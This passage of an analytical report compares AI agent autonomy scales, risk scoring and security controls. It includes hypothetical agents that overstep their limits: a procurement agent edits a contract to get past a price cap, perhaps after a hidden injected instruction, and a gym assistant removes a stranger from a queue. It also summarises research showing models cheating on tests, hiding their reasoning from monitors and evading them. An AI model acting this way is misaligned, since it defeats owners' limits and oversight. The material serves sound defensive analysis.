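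Josh Woodruff created the framework. His company, MassiveScale.AI, offers training and certification for it, so he has a commercial interest in its success. In April, the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) announced an agreement to transfer stewardship of the framework to the alliance's AI foundation, with Woodruff still leading its development.

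The four job titles then appeared in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), released for open peer review on 22 June. The "control plane" is the set of tools and rules through which an owner directs and monitors agents. Comments on the main paper defining it, the alliance's *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), closed on 10 July, and the alliance promised a final version. Woodruff's four levels therefore seem more likely than Reavis's six to become the alliance's usual scale, though inclusion in papers under review falls short of formal adoption.

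### Where the scales disagree

| What the agent may do | AWS scope | Reavis level | Agentic Trust Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform and advise while a person acts | 1 | 0 | Intern, but advice on actions starts at Junior |
| Act after approval of each action | 2 | 1 | Junior |
| Carry out a whole plan after one approval | None | 2 | None |
| Act alone within set limits | 3, or 4 if it starts its own work | 3 | Senior |
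| Act alone across a broad area | 3, or 4 if it starts its own work | 4 | Principal |
| Set its own goals or change its own behaviour | 4, in part | 5 | None |

The third row shows the clearest gap. A manager might ask the calendar agent to arrange forty project meetings, then approve the schedule it proposes. At Reavis's Level 2, the agent then sends all forty invitations. AWS requires approval for every consequential action at Scope 2, and at Scope 3 it describes an agent that plans as it goes, without further approval. Neither scope fits this case, because the manager reviewed the full plan but did not approve each invitation.

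This arrangement deserves its own level. The manager can judge the schedule as a whole, which is easier than judging forty separate requests. But any mistake she misses will affect many meetings, and the agent may run into a situation the plan doesn't cover. Reavis therefore wants people to be able to follow the work, pause it and roll it back to an earlier point.

The scales also differ on whether it matters who starts the work. AWS uses this to separate Scope 3 from Scope 4. The Cloud Security Alliance matches Senior agents to Scope 3, but its examples of Senior work include reordering stock. An agent that reorders whenever supplies run low starts its own work, which AWS treats as a mark of Scope 4. A company that relied on this match could choose safeguards meant for a less independent agent.

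AWS and Reavis seem to contradict each other on the highest level of autonomy. AWS lists safeguards for Scope 4 and advises companies to be "cautious and selective" about using it. Reavis says Level 5 isn't appropriate for enterprises today because the mechanisms needed to control it safely don't exist yet, and that companies should treat it as a research question.

AWS and Reavis are partly talking about different things. AWS's Scope 4 includes the scheduler that reads meeting summaries, which Reavis would probably put at Level 3 or 4. But AWS also lists autonomous goal setting and "recursive self-improvement" as characteristics of Scope 4, and these come close to what Reavis rules out. AWS's reference page says a Scope 4 agent must never operate outside its designed purpose. That is sensible for a scheduler, but much harder to guarantee for an agent that can expand its own capabilities.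 Reavis is more convincing here because he separates such agents from those that merely start their own work, while AWS puts both in Scope 4.

Other scales define the highest level differently. In the *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* scheme, an A4 agent can delegate some of its authority to other agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the highest level, the user can only watch. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several such scales and notes that they include fully autonomous agents, although none is yet in operation. AWS's definition, however, is broad enough to include an agent that a company could build for its meeting room.

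A level number therefore means little unless the scale is named. In Woodruff's framework, "Level 2" means that a human approves every action, while in Reavis's proposal it means that a human approves a whole plan. The CSA published both within a week. Reavis suggested using only three levels (human-controlled, bounded and broad), which would remove most of these mismatches but would no longer distinguish approving one invitation from approving forty.

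### How an agent moves between levels

AWS recommends starting at Scope 1 or 2 and moving up as the organisation gains confidence and its security improves. It also recommends "graceful degradation", where the system automatically reduces an agent's autonomy when monitoring detects a security event or unusual behaviour. The calendar agent might have to ask before each booking again, or lose access to some calendars, while people investigate. In serious cases the system could switch it off. Reavis considers a similar rule, under which an agent drops from Level 3 to Level 1 during a security incident or in an unusually sensitive setting.

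This protects only against problems that a person or system detects. The gym assistant used a function available to every user of the booking software, so a monitor that checks for forbidden actions might not have flagged it.

AWS says little about how an agent regains autonomy. Huang requires people to find the root cause, check the safeguards and improve them if necessary, and test the agent at the lower level. The head of security must then approve its return to the higher level.

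The Agentic Trust Framework has the most detailed rules for moving up. Before each promotion, an agent has to pass five "gates", as the Cloud Security Alliance describes them:

- Performance: The agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior. Its accuracy must exceed 95% for promotion to Senior and 99% for promotion to Principal.
- Security: Every promotion requires a check for vulnerabilities and a configuration audit. Penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, begins with promotion to Senior, and adversarial testing with promotion to Principal.
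- Business value: The organisation must define what success means and show a measurable benefit.
- Incident record: The agent must have had no critical incidents at its current level.
- Sign-off: The technical and business owners approve every promotion. The security team joins them for Senior, and a risk committee for Principal.

A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent.

These rules are much more concrete than a general recommendation to proceed gradually, and they require an organisation to keep evidence. But meeting the thresholds is weak evidence that an agent is safe. An agent that caused critical incidents at random, on average once a year, would still have about an 86% chance of going eight weeks without one. An agent that makes 1,000 payments a night could get nine wrong every night and still meet the 99% requirement. A sensible owner would set the thresholds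 according to how much harm a mistake could do.

The 95% requirement has another weakness. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the figure for Junior agents as how often people accept the agent's recommendations, but its table of gates calls it accuracy. The acceptance rate reflects accuracy only if reviewers check the recommendations. If they approve them without reading, an inaccurate agent can be promoted. The alliance names "approval fatigue" as a main risk with Junior agents.

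The Cloud Security Alliance supports the method with the case of an unnamed healthcare IT team. After an automated workflow with too many privileges nearly caused an incident, the team gave a new agent read-only access for two weeks, then let it propose fixes for four weeks, each requiring human approval. People approved more than 95% of the proposals unchanged, and the team gained clear logs and a clear owner for the agent. This is encouraging, but the case ends before the agent acts alone, when the promotion rules matter most.

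The job titles can also mislead. An intern has usually learned a great deal by the time they become a senior employee, but an agent may not have changed at all by the time it is promoted, and there is only more evidence about it. If the supplier then replaces the underlying model, much of that evidence is about the old system. None of the five gates covers this case.

The minimum times from Intern to Principal add up to fourteen weeks. Huang's example deployment path takes 18 to 24 months to reach the highest cell of his grid. Neither source gives data to show that its period is long enough.

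### Objections to levels

A single agent can be hard to grade because it may need several levels at once. Reavis notes that an agent might deserve Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others. The calendar agent could read calendars freely and book internal meetings alone, but ask before inviting a client. Huang describes an agent that changes computer settings on its own in test environments but needs approval in live ones. He puts it in the middle column of his grid, although its autonomy isn't intermediate in either environment.

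Frameworks could instead grade each kind of action separately. Parasuraman and colleagues did something similar in automation research long ago, when they refined the older ten-level scale into a model of types and levels, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. Reavis suggests a matrix that combines levels with capabilities. For payments, it might require approval of every transaction at Level 1, a limit on each batch at Level 2, and limits on amounts and suppliers at Level 3.

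This works well for the engineers who set permissions but less well for a board or an insurer that wants a single grade. Reavis also worries that the scheme could become unwieldy. If a single grade is needed, the safest one to report is the highest level at which the agent can do anything consequential.

Levels are also hard to verify, and Reavis leaves open how to audit one. He does say that technical barriers must enforce the limits. A policy that confines an agent to test systems is meaningless if the agent can also reach the live ones. AWS similarly argues for enforcing limits outside the model. An auditor can then test the barrier directly, for example by trying to make the calendar agent send an invitation that nobody approved.

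A level that depends on the agent's own judgement is harder to test. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies a scale by Mirsky, in which an agent reaches L3 only if it can recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. The agents in the study sent emails, ran commands and managed files on their own, but they appeared to be at L2 because they couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owners. If Reavis's Level 3 relied on such an agent to notice its own limits, the safeguard would fail when the owner needed it. A $1,000 spending cap in the payment software doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, though it wouldn't block a foolish $900 purchase.

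Capability tests don't determine an agent's autonomy level either, because they measure what an agent can do, whereas AWS and Reavis grade how freely its owner lets it act. *Defining AI Agents* finds that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue for treating autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A maximum level is easier to check than an exact one, but someone still has to check it, and check it again when the agent changes.

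Academic critics go further and question whether autonomy levels describe human control at all. Manheim and Homewood (2025) report in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo reviewed the criticisms of levels and agreed with them. These criticisms concern people losing track of what a system is doing, changes of context and problems of trust.

Manheim and Homewood think these failures have a common explanation: levels focus on who decides and who acts, but the failures mostly happen earlier, when the person has already misunderstood the situation. Levels are usually defined around a single loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with a person either inside or outside it. John Boyd, the military strategist who devised the loop, put most of its complexity into orienting, or making sense of the situation.

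The gym case shows how this could happen. If the assistant had been in Scope 2 and had asked its user to approve "a change to the waiting list", he might well have agreed without realising that the change would remove a stranger. The outcome would have been the same, even with a person in the loop and the correct label on the agent. A better approval prompt would have helped him, but no scope or level guarantees one.

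Reavis partly accepts the point about context, saying that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk and that Level 3 means something very different for easily reversible actions than for financial transactions. Lowering the level in sensitive settings also partly addresses the problem, but only for settings that someone has foreseen and written into a rule.

He also mentions drone frameworks, which handle context better than the car scale does. They account for the complexity of the mission, the surroundings and the possible consequences of failure, so a drone that flies itself faces stricter requirements over a crowded city. A similar scheme for agents would need one rating for independence and another for the setting. It would be harder to remember than a single digit, and an auditor still couldn't tell from it whether the person supervising the agent understood what it was doing.

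## How does a grade of autonomy turn into required controls?

A level or scope describes an agent but doesn't specify which safeguards the agent needs before it may run at that level. The frameworks differ in how they determine those safeguards. AWS and Reavis attach safeguards to each grade. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) makes autonomy one factor in a risk score, then uses the score to decide how much of its control catalogue applies. OWASP doesn't use grades and starts from the ways agents go wrong.

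### Identity and perimeters in AWS's four scopes

AWS groups its safeguards into six "security dimensions": identity (who is acting and with whose rights), memory and data, logging, controls on the agent and its model, perimeters (the limits on what the agent may do), and orchestration (how the agent combines tools and steps). AWS describes what changes in each dimension from scope to scope in its security blog post on the matrix.

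| Scope | Identity | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| 1: read-only | Authenticate the user and the service; allow read-only access to the few systems the task needs | Fixed limits and quotas, written into the software |
| 2: acts after approval | Verify the identity of whoever approves | People approve changes to the limits; extra access expires |
| 3: acts alone once started | Authenticate the agent itself; delegate authority to it | Software checks the limits during the run and can adjust them |
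| 4: starts its own work | Verify the agent continuously and attest to its identity | Limits that depend on context and adjust themselves |

At Scope 1, AWS's calendar agent can only read the calendar, and the company needs to know which employee is asking. At Scope 2, a person must approve the agent's changes, which gives attackers a reason to forge approvals. AWS therefore suggests multi-factor authentication for approvers, cryptographic signatures on their decisions, and approvals that expire so that an attacker can't reuse an old one.

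At Scope 3, AWS wants the agent to have its own identity but to use only the rights of the employee who asks it to book a meeting. This is meant to avoid the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a more privileged program to act for them. For example, if the agent could read every calendar in the company, a new recruit could ask it when the chief executive was meeting the lawyers.

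That rule is hard to apply at Scope 4. AWS writes that the agent books the whiteboard session with the identity of the user requesting it, but in this example nobody requests it, because the agent finds the plan in a meeting summary. The company has to decide beforehand whose rights apply. If it gives the agent broad rights of its own, the confused deputy problem returns, because anyone who can influence the summary can get the agent to use those rights for them.

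In the perimeter column, the read-only agent has hard-coded limits, while the agent that nobody supervises has "self-adjusting boundaries" and "autonomous limit adaptation". Taken literally, this means the agent that most needs limits has the ones that are easiest to change. AWS argues that fixed limits would stop a highly autonomous agent from finding creative solutions, though it also wants such agents never to leave their designed purpose.

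Two limits can meet both aims. The owner of the overnight procurement agent could set a nightly spending ceiling that only the finance director can change, and let software adjust a lower working limit in response to prices or unusual orders. AWS's table doesn't call for an outer limit like this, but its later post on the four principles comes closer. In that post, AWS expects some boundaries to remain permanent however well an agent performs, because the consequences of certain actions would be unacceptable.

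It is also unclear whether the columns are cumulative, so that a Scope 4 agent needs everything listed for the lower scopes too. AWS explains on its public-sector blog that the foundation stays the same and that the number of AI-specific controls an organisation adds to it changes with autonomy. That suggests a cumulative reading, which is also the safer one. But many entries are too vague to check. An auditor can test whether an approval expires after an hour, but it is much harder to say what would count as lacking "context-aware constraints".

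### Who signs, and how often someone looks again

Reavis attaches both management and technical duties to his levels. In his proposal, a business owner alone might approve a Level 1 system, where a person agrees to each action. Level 2 might need approval from a manager and the security team, and Level 3 from a formal review board. At Level 4, where the AI works across a broad area while people watch for anomalies, an executive should authorise the system and accept the risk in writing.

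Reviews also become more frequent as autonomy increases. Reavis suggests that a Level 1 system might need one a year and a Level 4 system one a week, but he gives no interval for the levels in between. The weekly review is for checking that the monitoring works, that nobody has missed an anomaly, and that the executive's acceptance of the risk still makes sense. The agent still needs monitoring between reviews, because an overnight procurement agent could make seven nights of payments before the next one.

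A team that wants more autonomy for its agent has to persuade more senior people to sign off, which Reavis calls a "natural forcing function". This seems right, and the rule takes little effort to set up. But it also gives the team a reason to understate its agent's autonomy by calling it Level 2, particularly if nobody else checks. Having a security team check the agent's actual permissions before the form goes to anyone would remove most of that temptation.

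A bigger difficulty is that the level does not reflect what the agent handles. An agent that adjusts cloud capacity at Level 4 would go to an executive, while one that pays out millions at Level 1 would go to a business owner. Reavis proposes combining levels with capabilities to address this. He also asks whether any AI should have Level 4 autonomy over payments, physical systems or irreversible actions, and leaves the answer to each organisation.

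### A score with four factors

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) takes account of these other matters from the start. The alliance released the paper on 12 November 2025, nine days before AWS published its matrix. An assessor begins by asking what the worst case would be if the system made a mistake or somebody misused it, and then calculates:

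System risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

- Criticality is how much the business depends on the system. It rises if the system sits where it can control identities, payments or the release of code, or if nothing could realistically replace it.
- Autonomy is low if the system only makes recommendations, which people then review. It is medium if the system takes bounded actions under approvals, rate limits or policy constraints. It is high if the system chains tools together, launches jobs, creates other agents or adjusts its own instructions.
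- Permission runs from narrow, read-only access to non-sensitive data up to changing live systems, impersonating users or handling encryption keys.
- Impact is the greatest plausible harm from one bad event. The assessor considers the data that could leak, the systems that could fail, the bad decisions that could multiply, and the other models or agents that could pick up false information.

The result places the system in a Low, Medium or High tier, and the tier determines how many controls it needs.

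Descriptions of the scale are inconsistent. The alliance writes of a five-point scale but prints a table with three ranks (1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high). *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, a web page on ways of measuring AI risk, describes CBRA as having ranks from 1 to 4 and a maximum score of 256. It puts Low at 1 to 6, Medium at 7 to 24, and High at 25 and above. The alliance's own text has neither the four ranks nor any numerical boundaries, so those figures are second-hand.

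The alliance gives two examples. A tool that suggests content for marketers gets 1 on every factor, for a score of 1. An agent that can change access policies on live systems gets 3, 2, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54, but the alliance prints a score of 48. No four ranks from 1 to 3 multiply to 48, though ranks up to 4 can, for instance 4 × 3 × 2 × 2. The same figure appeared two weeks earlier in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a preview of the paper, so it may be left over from a draft with a different scale.

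The slip matters because of where the second-hand boundaries fall:

| System | Calculation | Score | Tier, on the second-hand boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content helper | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | Low |
| Access-policy agent, printed score | None that fits the printed ranks | 48 | High |
| The same, with one factor halved | 48 ÷ 2 | 24 | Medium |
| Access-policy agent, printed ranks | 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 | 54 | High |
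| The same, with autonomy cut from 2 to 1 | 3 × 1 × 3 × 3 | 27 | High |

Halving one factor lowers the score from 48 to 24, the highest score that still counts as Medium, so the owner could drop some of the most demanding safeguards. If the printed ranks are right, the same improvement gives a score of 27 and the agent stays in the High tier. An organisation that wants to use CBRA should therefore write down its own scale and boundaries before it scores anything, because otherwise somebody will choose them later with a particular project in mind.

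### Is multiplication the right operation?

CBRA's ranks show that high is worse than medium but not how much worse, and multiplying them requires that information. A system with two medium factors and two low ones scores 4, while a system with one high factor and three low ones scores 3. If "high" counted as 5 instead of 3, the order would be reversed, and CBRA doesn't explain why 3 is the better number.

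The ranks also determine which improvements lower the score the most. Lowering a factor from medium to low always halves the score, whereas lowering it from high to medium reduces the score by only a third. For autonomy this seems backwards, because putting firm limits on an agent that had none probably prevents more harm than turning an agent with firm limits into an adviser.

An agent with maximum autonomy and a 1 on everything else scores 4 on a scale of 1 to 4, and 3 on the printed scale. Both scores fall in the Low tier under the boundaries reported second-hand, so an agent that creates other agents and runs for weeks would be rated about as risky as a marketing tool.

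The alliance has a good reply to this. When it released CBRA, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) said that the score quantifies "the potential consequences of failure or misuse". An agent that can't reach anything important can't do much damage, however autonomous it is. The paper gives the example of an agent that sorts someone's inbox and drafts replies by itself. The user would probably notice a serious mistake, and the harm would be small. The definition of impact also supports this reply, because the assessor has to judge the harm that could follow "given the permissions and autonomy you granted". An impact score of 1 should therefore mean that the assessor has already considered the agent's autonomy and judged it harmless.

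But this counts autonomy twice, once as a factor and once within impact. Multiplying the factors also assumes they are independent, which *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics* notes may not be true. And the reply works only if the other ranks are correct. The owner of the gym assistant would probably have given it a 1 for permission, because it used an ordinary customer's account and nobody knew that the account could remove strangers from a queue.

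The opposite case is a system with little autonomy but grave consequences. The alliance puts an AI that recommends treatments or doses in the High tier, because clinicians might trust a wrong recommendation. An assessor might fairly give this system 3 for criticality, 1 for autonomy (it only advises), 2 for permission (it reads patient records) and 3 for impact. It would score 18, a third of the access-policy agent's 54. The alliance considers both high-risk, so asking about the worst case works better here than the formula.

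The scoring is also circular, because the score determines which safeguards a system needs, and safeguards lower the score. An owner could add an approval step, move the agent from High to Medium, and then find that the Medium tier doesn't require the approval step. To prevent this, any safeguard that lowered a score has to become mandatory for as long as that score stands. The Cloud Security Alliance partly addresses the problem by asking suppliers for data proving that the controls are in use, and by calling for a new score at purchase, at renewal and after any material change.

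The formula also grades autonomy in less detail than the levels and scopes do. Its medium rank covers both an agent that waits for approval of every action (Reavis's Level 1, AWS's Scope 2) and one that acts alone within a spending limit (Level 3, Scope 3). Reavis hopes his levels will make the autonomy rating less subjective, but he doesn't explain how the six levels would fit the ranks.

CBRA is more useful if nobody relies on the overall score. The alliance tells assessors to keep all four ranks and the reasons for them, since two systems with the same score can have very different weaknesses. An engineer can tell from ranks of 3, 2, 3 and 3 that she should start with permissions and impact, which she couldn't tell from the score of 54 alone.

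### The catalogue behind the tiers

The tiers feed into the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), which was at version 1.0 when the CBRA paper came out. According to Bregkou, the AICM contains everything in the alliance's older cloud computing matrix and adds a model security domain, with 13 controls against threats such as model tampering and theft. Version 1.0 introduced that domain, although Virtualization Review lists it among the changes in version 1.1.

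The catalogue has 18 domains, most of them familiar from ordinary IT security, such as identity and access management, incident response and business continuity. It also assigns work to five roles. Model providers train the models, cloud service providers supply the infrastructure, and application providers build products. Orchestrated service providers run the layer that connects models with applications, and AI customers use the result.

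The same control can require different work from each role. Control A&A-02, for example, calls for an independent audit at least once a year. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), providers must hire qualified independent assessors, while customers read the provider's audit report, look for gaps that matter to their own use, and raise concerns. The company with the procurement agent is a customer, and it could do all this diligently without checking the permissions it gave the agent. It therefore also needs the next control, A&A-03, under which customers evaluate their own use of AI against the risk they are prepared to accept.

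A&A-03 is also one of the places that mention autonomy by name. Its guidelines prioritise assessing high-risk applications that involve sensitive data, autonomous decision-making or contact with the public. Otherwise, an organisation has to collect the relevant controls from several domains. CBRA points to identity and access management for privileged actions, application security for fail-safe logic, and business continuity for ways to let a person take over. The AICM spreadsheet sorts controls by type, owner, relevance, lifecycle stage and threat, but not by autonomy, so an organisation can't filter it for "Level 3".

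CBRA is supposed to do that filtering, and it does so in broad terms:

- A Low system gets an AI policy, basic data protection, access controls, rules on acceptable use and simple tests of its output.
- A Medium system also gets adversarial testing, checks on training data, monitoring and a plan for AI incidents, plus bias audits if it makes decisions about people.
- A High system gets every relevant control. If it is an agent, it also needs firm limits on its actions and a kill switch.

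The alliance gives the example of an organisation reporting that it applied 150 controls to a Medium system and every control in the catalogue to a High one. It doesn't name the 150, so two companies could choose different sets and give the same report. The tiers also don't match the catalogue closely. CBRA calls for an independent audit of High systems at least once a year, but A&A-02 already specifies this without mentioning risk. CBRA changes the requirement only at the bottom of the range, where a periodic management review may replace the audit.

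### Starting from what can go wrong

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications has no levels or scores. For each of ten risks, OWASP describes how the problem arises, gives example attacks and recommends ways to prevent it.

| Risk | What happens | A typical safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hostile text redirects the agent to another goal | Treat all outside text as untrusted |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Restrict what each tool accepts |
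| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits the agent's access rights | Short-lived rights for a single task |
| Supply-chain weaknesses | A tool, model or plug-in arrives compromised | Check the origin of every component |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that nobody intended | Run code in an isolated environment |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information stays in the agent's memory | Validate what the agent stores |
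| Insecure communication between agents | An attacker forges or alters messages | Authenticate and sign messages |
| Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others | Automatic cut-offs between systems |
| Exploitation of human trust | A person approves something because the agent sounds convincing | Separate confirmation of risky actions |
| Rogue agents | An agent departs from its intended behaviour | Monitoring and a way to shut it off |

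Each safeguard comes with a reason, which makes the list easier to use than a catalogue of 247 objectives. An engineer who knows that an agent never communicates with other agents can skip the row on forged messages and explain why. With AWS's table, she would have to work out what "agent identity attestation" is supposed to prevent.

OWASP addresses autonomy through a principle it calls "least agency", which extends the older idea of least privilege. Under this principle, developers shouldn't give an agent independence that the task doesn't need. For a calendar agent, they would ask whether it has to start its own work before asking how to secure an agent that does. AWS and the CSA mostly take the chosen level of autonomy as given and supply safeguards for it.

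OWASP's list ranks risks the same way for every agent, regardless of how much damage the agent could do. Goal hijack threatens both a calendar agent that can only read and a procurement agent that can pay, but the damage would be very different. Most of the risks also assume an attacker. Tool misuse is a partial exception because it includes harm from ambiguous instructions, which is close to what happened at the gym. OWASP's broader 2025 paper on the state of agentic AI security and governance surveys governance models and regulations but doesn't turn them into a scale either.

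A company can combine this approach with the alliance's. Because the AICM links each control to threats, a team could start with a risk such as memory poisoning, find the matching controls, and use CBRA to decide how thoroughly to apply them. The alliance's guidelines for AI customers already refer readers to an OWASP top ten, though it is the older list for language-model applications, not the one for agents.

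### Limits outside the agent

Whichever route a company takes, it ends up with a list of things the agent must not do. AWS and Reavis both want software outside the agent to enforce that list, so that enforcement doesn't depend on a prompt or a written policy.

Reavis describes two mechanisms. At Level 1, a gate holds every action the agent proposes until a person approves it. At Level 3, a program checks each action against machine-readable limits, then allows it, blocks it and records the attempt, or sends it to a person. AWS calls its version the "security box". Everything that passes between the agent and the outside world goes through the box, which applies fixed rules about tools, operations and data. It can inspect the details of a request as well as the name of the tool. If the procurement agent tried to pay $40,000 to an unknown supplier, the box could block the payment because of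 the amount or the payee, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

CBRA introduces firm limits on actions only for High systems, whereas AWS treats them as the starting point for any agent. AWS has the better argument, even though it sells a product that enforces such limits. An agent earns a low CBRA score partly because its permissions are narrow, but unless something enforces those permissions, its permission score of 1 reflects only what the owner intended.

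A 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey suggests that a written policy is poor protection against AI agents exceeding their permissions. Half of respondents had at least partly documented policies on agents, and 31% had formally adopted one, but only 8% said that agents never exceed their intended permissions. The survey doesn't prove that outside enforcement would have prevented the violations.

AWS goes further and says that manipulating the model cannot bypass such controls. This is true of actions the rules forbid, but an attacker can still get the agent to do harmful things the rules permit, and such gaps make the controls much less useful. For example, if the procurement agent can't make a large payment but can email a clerk to ask for it, the limit depends on the clerk. AWS lets teams write rules in ordinary language. Software turns these into formal policies for the teams to review,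 and AWS uses mathematical methods to verify that the system enforces them. These methods can show that the software applies a rule correctly, but not that the company chose the right rule.

AWS also expects that specialised AI agents may one day replace some of the fixed rules, because they could consider more context. That would help with awkward cases, such as an urgent order from a new supplier. But it would again mean relying on a model to enforce a limit, and AWS argued for the box on the grounds that models do this unreliably. AWS says only experience and evaluation could justify the change.

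Even a fixed rule can fail if an attacker can change the information it checks. A company might allow the procurement agent to pay an invoice only if it matches a signed contract. In the six agencies' story, the attacker used the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments, so the altered contract would have satisfied the rule. The company would also have to prevent the agent that pays suppliers from editing their contracts, a separation auditors have long expected for human staff.

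## What must be recorded, disclosed and reported?

When an altered contract gets a payment past the automatic checks, the company can find out what happened only if it kept good records. Customers, victims and regulators depend on those records too, because an operator can't tell them what its agent did if it doesn't know. The frameworks place heavy demands on operators to keep records, but much lighter demands to show them to anyone.

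### What the operator logs

AWS's matrix adds entries to the log at every scope. The table below takes the main entries listed in AWS News and applies them to the procurement agent.

| Scope | What AWS adds to the log | What that records about a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1: read-only | Local activity | Which prices the agent looked up |
| 2: acts after approval | The agent's recommendations, people's decisions on them, and the steps of the approval process | What the agent proposed, who approved it and when |
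| 3: acts alone once started | Every action, the agent's reasoning, and long sessions as a whole | Each step of the night's work and the reasons the agent gave |
| 4: starts its own work | Behaviour around the clock, with software that looks for patterns, predicts trouble and links related incidents | How tonight's order differs from the agent's usual ones |

At Scope 2, AWS wants the log to record the approver's decision and the information that the agent and the approver exchange. An investigator can't tell from an entry that only reads "approved, 16:02" whether the clerk saw the price or just a message that an order was ready.

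At Scope 3 nobody approves the purchase, so there is no human decision to record. AWS introduces "reasoning chain capture" at this scope, which means storing the text in which the model works through a problem before it acts. This text replaces the person's decision in the log. It is a poor substitute in one respect, because an investigator can question a clerk who approved a purchase, and the clerk is accountable for that decision.

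Scope 4 agents produce more material than anyone can read, and AWS suggests that AI could help with the reviews. In October 2026 the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told the US Congress that leading AI developers already rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their own models during testing, because there is so much data. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports this testimony and new federal guidance that warns against relying on AI monitors alone. A company that runs a Scope 4 agent should probably have a person read a random sample of the logs, including some from nights when the monitor found nothing.

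AWS's *Securing Multi-Agent Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists audit and logging as an "Immediate Deployment Requirement", so a company shouldn't wait until the agent has proved useful to set them up. The matrix sets no retention period for the logs. An annual audit is of little use if the logs are deleted after a month, but logs kept for years accumulate prices, contracts and personal data that would be valuable to an attacker.

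### One purchase in the log

Suppose a clerk tells the procurement agent at 17:40 to restock the workshop overnight. The next morning the finance director notices that filters cost twice as much as they did last month. A good Scope 3 entry for the purchase might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 02:14 |
| Agent | Procurement agent, version 3.2 |
| Authority | Delegated by the head of purchasing, up to $10,000 an order |
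| Task | Clerk's request of 17:40 to restock the workshop |
| Read beforehand | Stock list; supplier's quote; supply contract, last changed at 01:52 |
| Action | Order 40 filters at $230 each, $9,200 in total |
| Limit check | Passed: below $10,000 and below the contract's maximum price |
| Recorded reasoning | Stock is low and the price is within the contract, so order 40 |
| Result | Supplier accepted the order |

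An investigator can see which version of the agent placed the order, whose authority it used and which limits the order satisfied, and none of this looks wrong at first. The most useful field is the list of what the agent read, because it includes the contract, which had been changed 22 minutes before the purchase. She looks up the change and finds that the agent itself raised the maximum price from $120 to $240. The software would have blocked the order without that change.

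She now needs to know what happened before 01:52. The agent may have opened an email from the supplier with a hidden instruction to update the price, which would make this an attack. Or the software may have rejected the order at the old maximum, and the agent then found it could edit the contract, a shortcut like the one the gym assistant took. She can tell these apart only if the log covers the whole session, which is why AWS asks for session tracking as well as individual actions. ISO/IEC 42001 allows a sparser log, perhaps holding only the clerk's request, which would not show her which of the two happened.

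Even a full log has limits. The entry shows that the agent used the head of purchasing's authority and that the quote was for $230, but not whether he knew about the order or whether the quote was genuine. If the agent could write to its own log, the line from 01:52 might also be missing.

### Is recorded reasoning good evidence?

The reasoning in that entry is true, but it leaves out the edit that made the purchase possible. Research on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, suggests that an investigator shouldn't conclude from this omission that the edit played no part in the agent's decision to order.

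In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how often reasoning models mention what influenced their answers. They asked two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, it did 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

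In another experiment, which is closer to the filter purchase, the researchers trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the scoring rewarded that answer. The models learned to choose the wrong answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of the setups they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. The explanations that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation was not a sign of honesty.

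Other evidence supports reading the reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI examined a model that cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only its actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Recorded reasoning is therefore most useful when nobody has trained the model to make it look good, which a company that buys an agent cannot easily check.

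How much a log of a model's reasoning reveals also depends on how hard the task is. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, that a model finds it much harder to hide its reasoning when it has to write out the steps to do the task. An elaborate fraud across many suppliers would probably leave traces in the text. Ordering filters is easy, and a model could do it with hardly any written reasoning, so the single line in the log is weak evidence of what drove the order.

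Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, and the percentages may be quite different for an agent on sale today, but the reasoning can still be useful without exact figures. If the text contains a plan to get around the price limit, that is strong evidence that the agent had one, but an explanation that mentions no such plan is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. The record of actions deserves more trust because software outside the model produced it.

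An investigator can also use the researchers' method and rerun the job in a copy of the company's systems, with and without the supplier's email, to see whether the agent still edits the contract. She would need many runs because an agent may act differently each time, but she would learn more about the cause this way than from explanations.

### What customers and the public are supposed to learn

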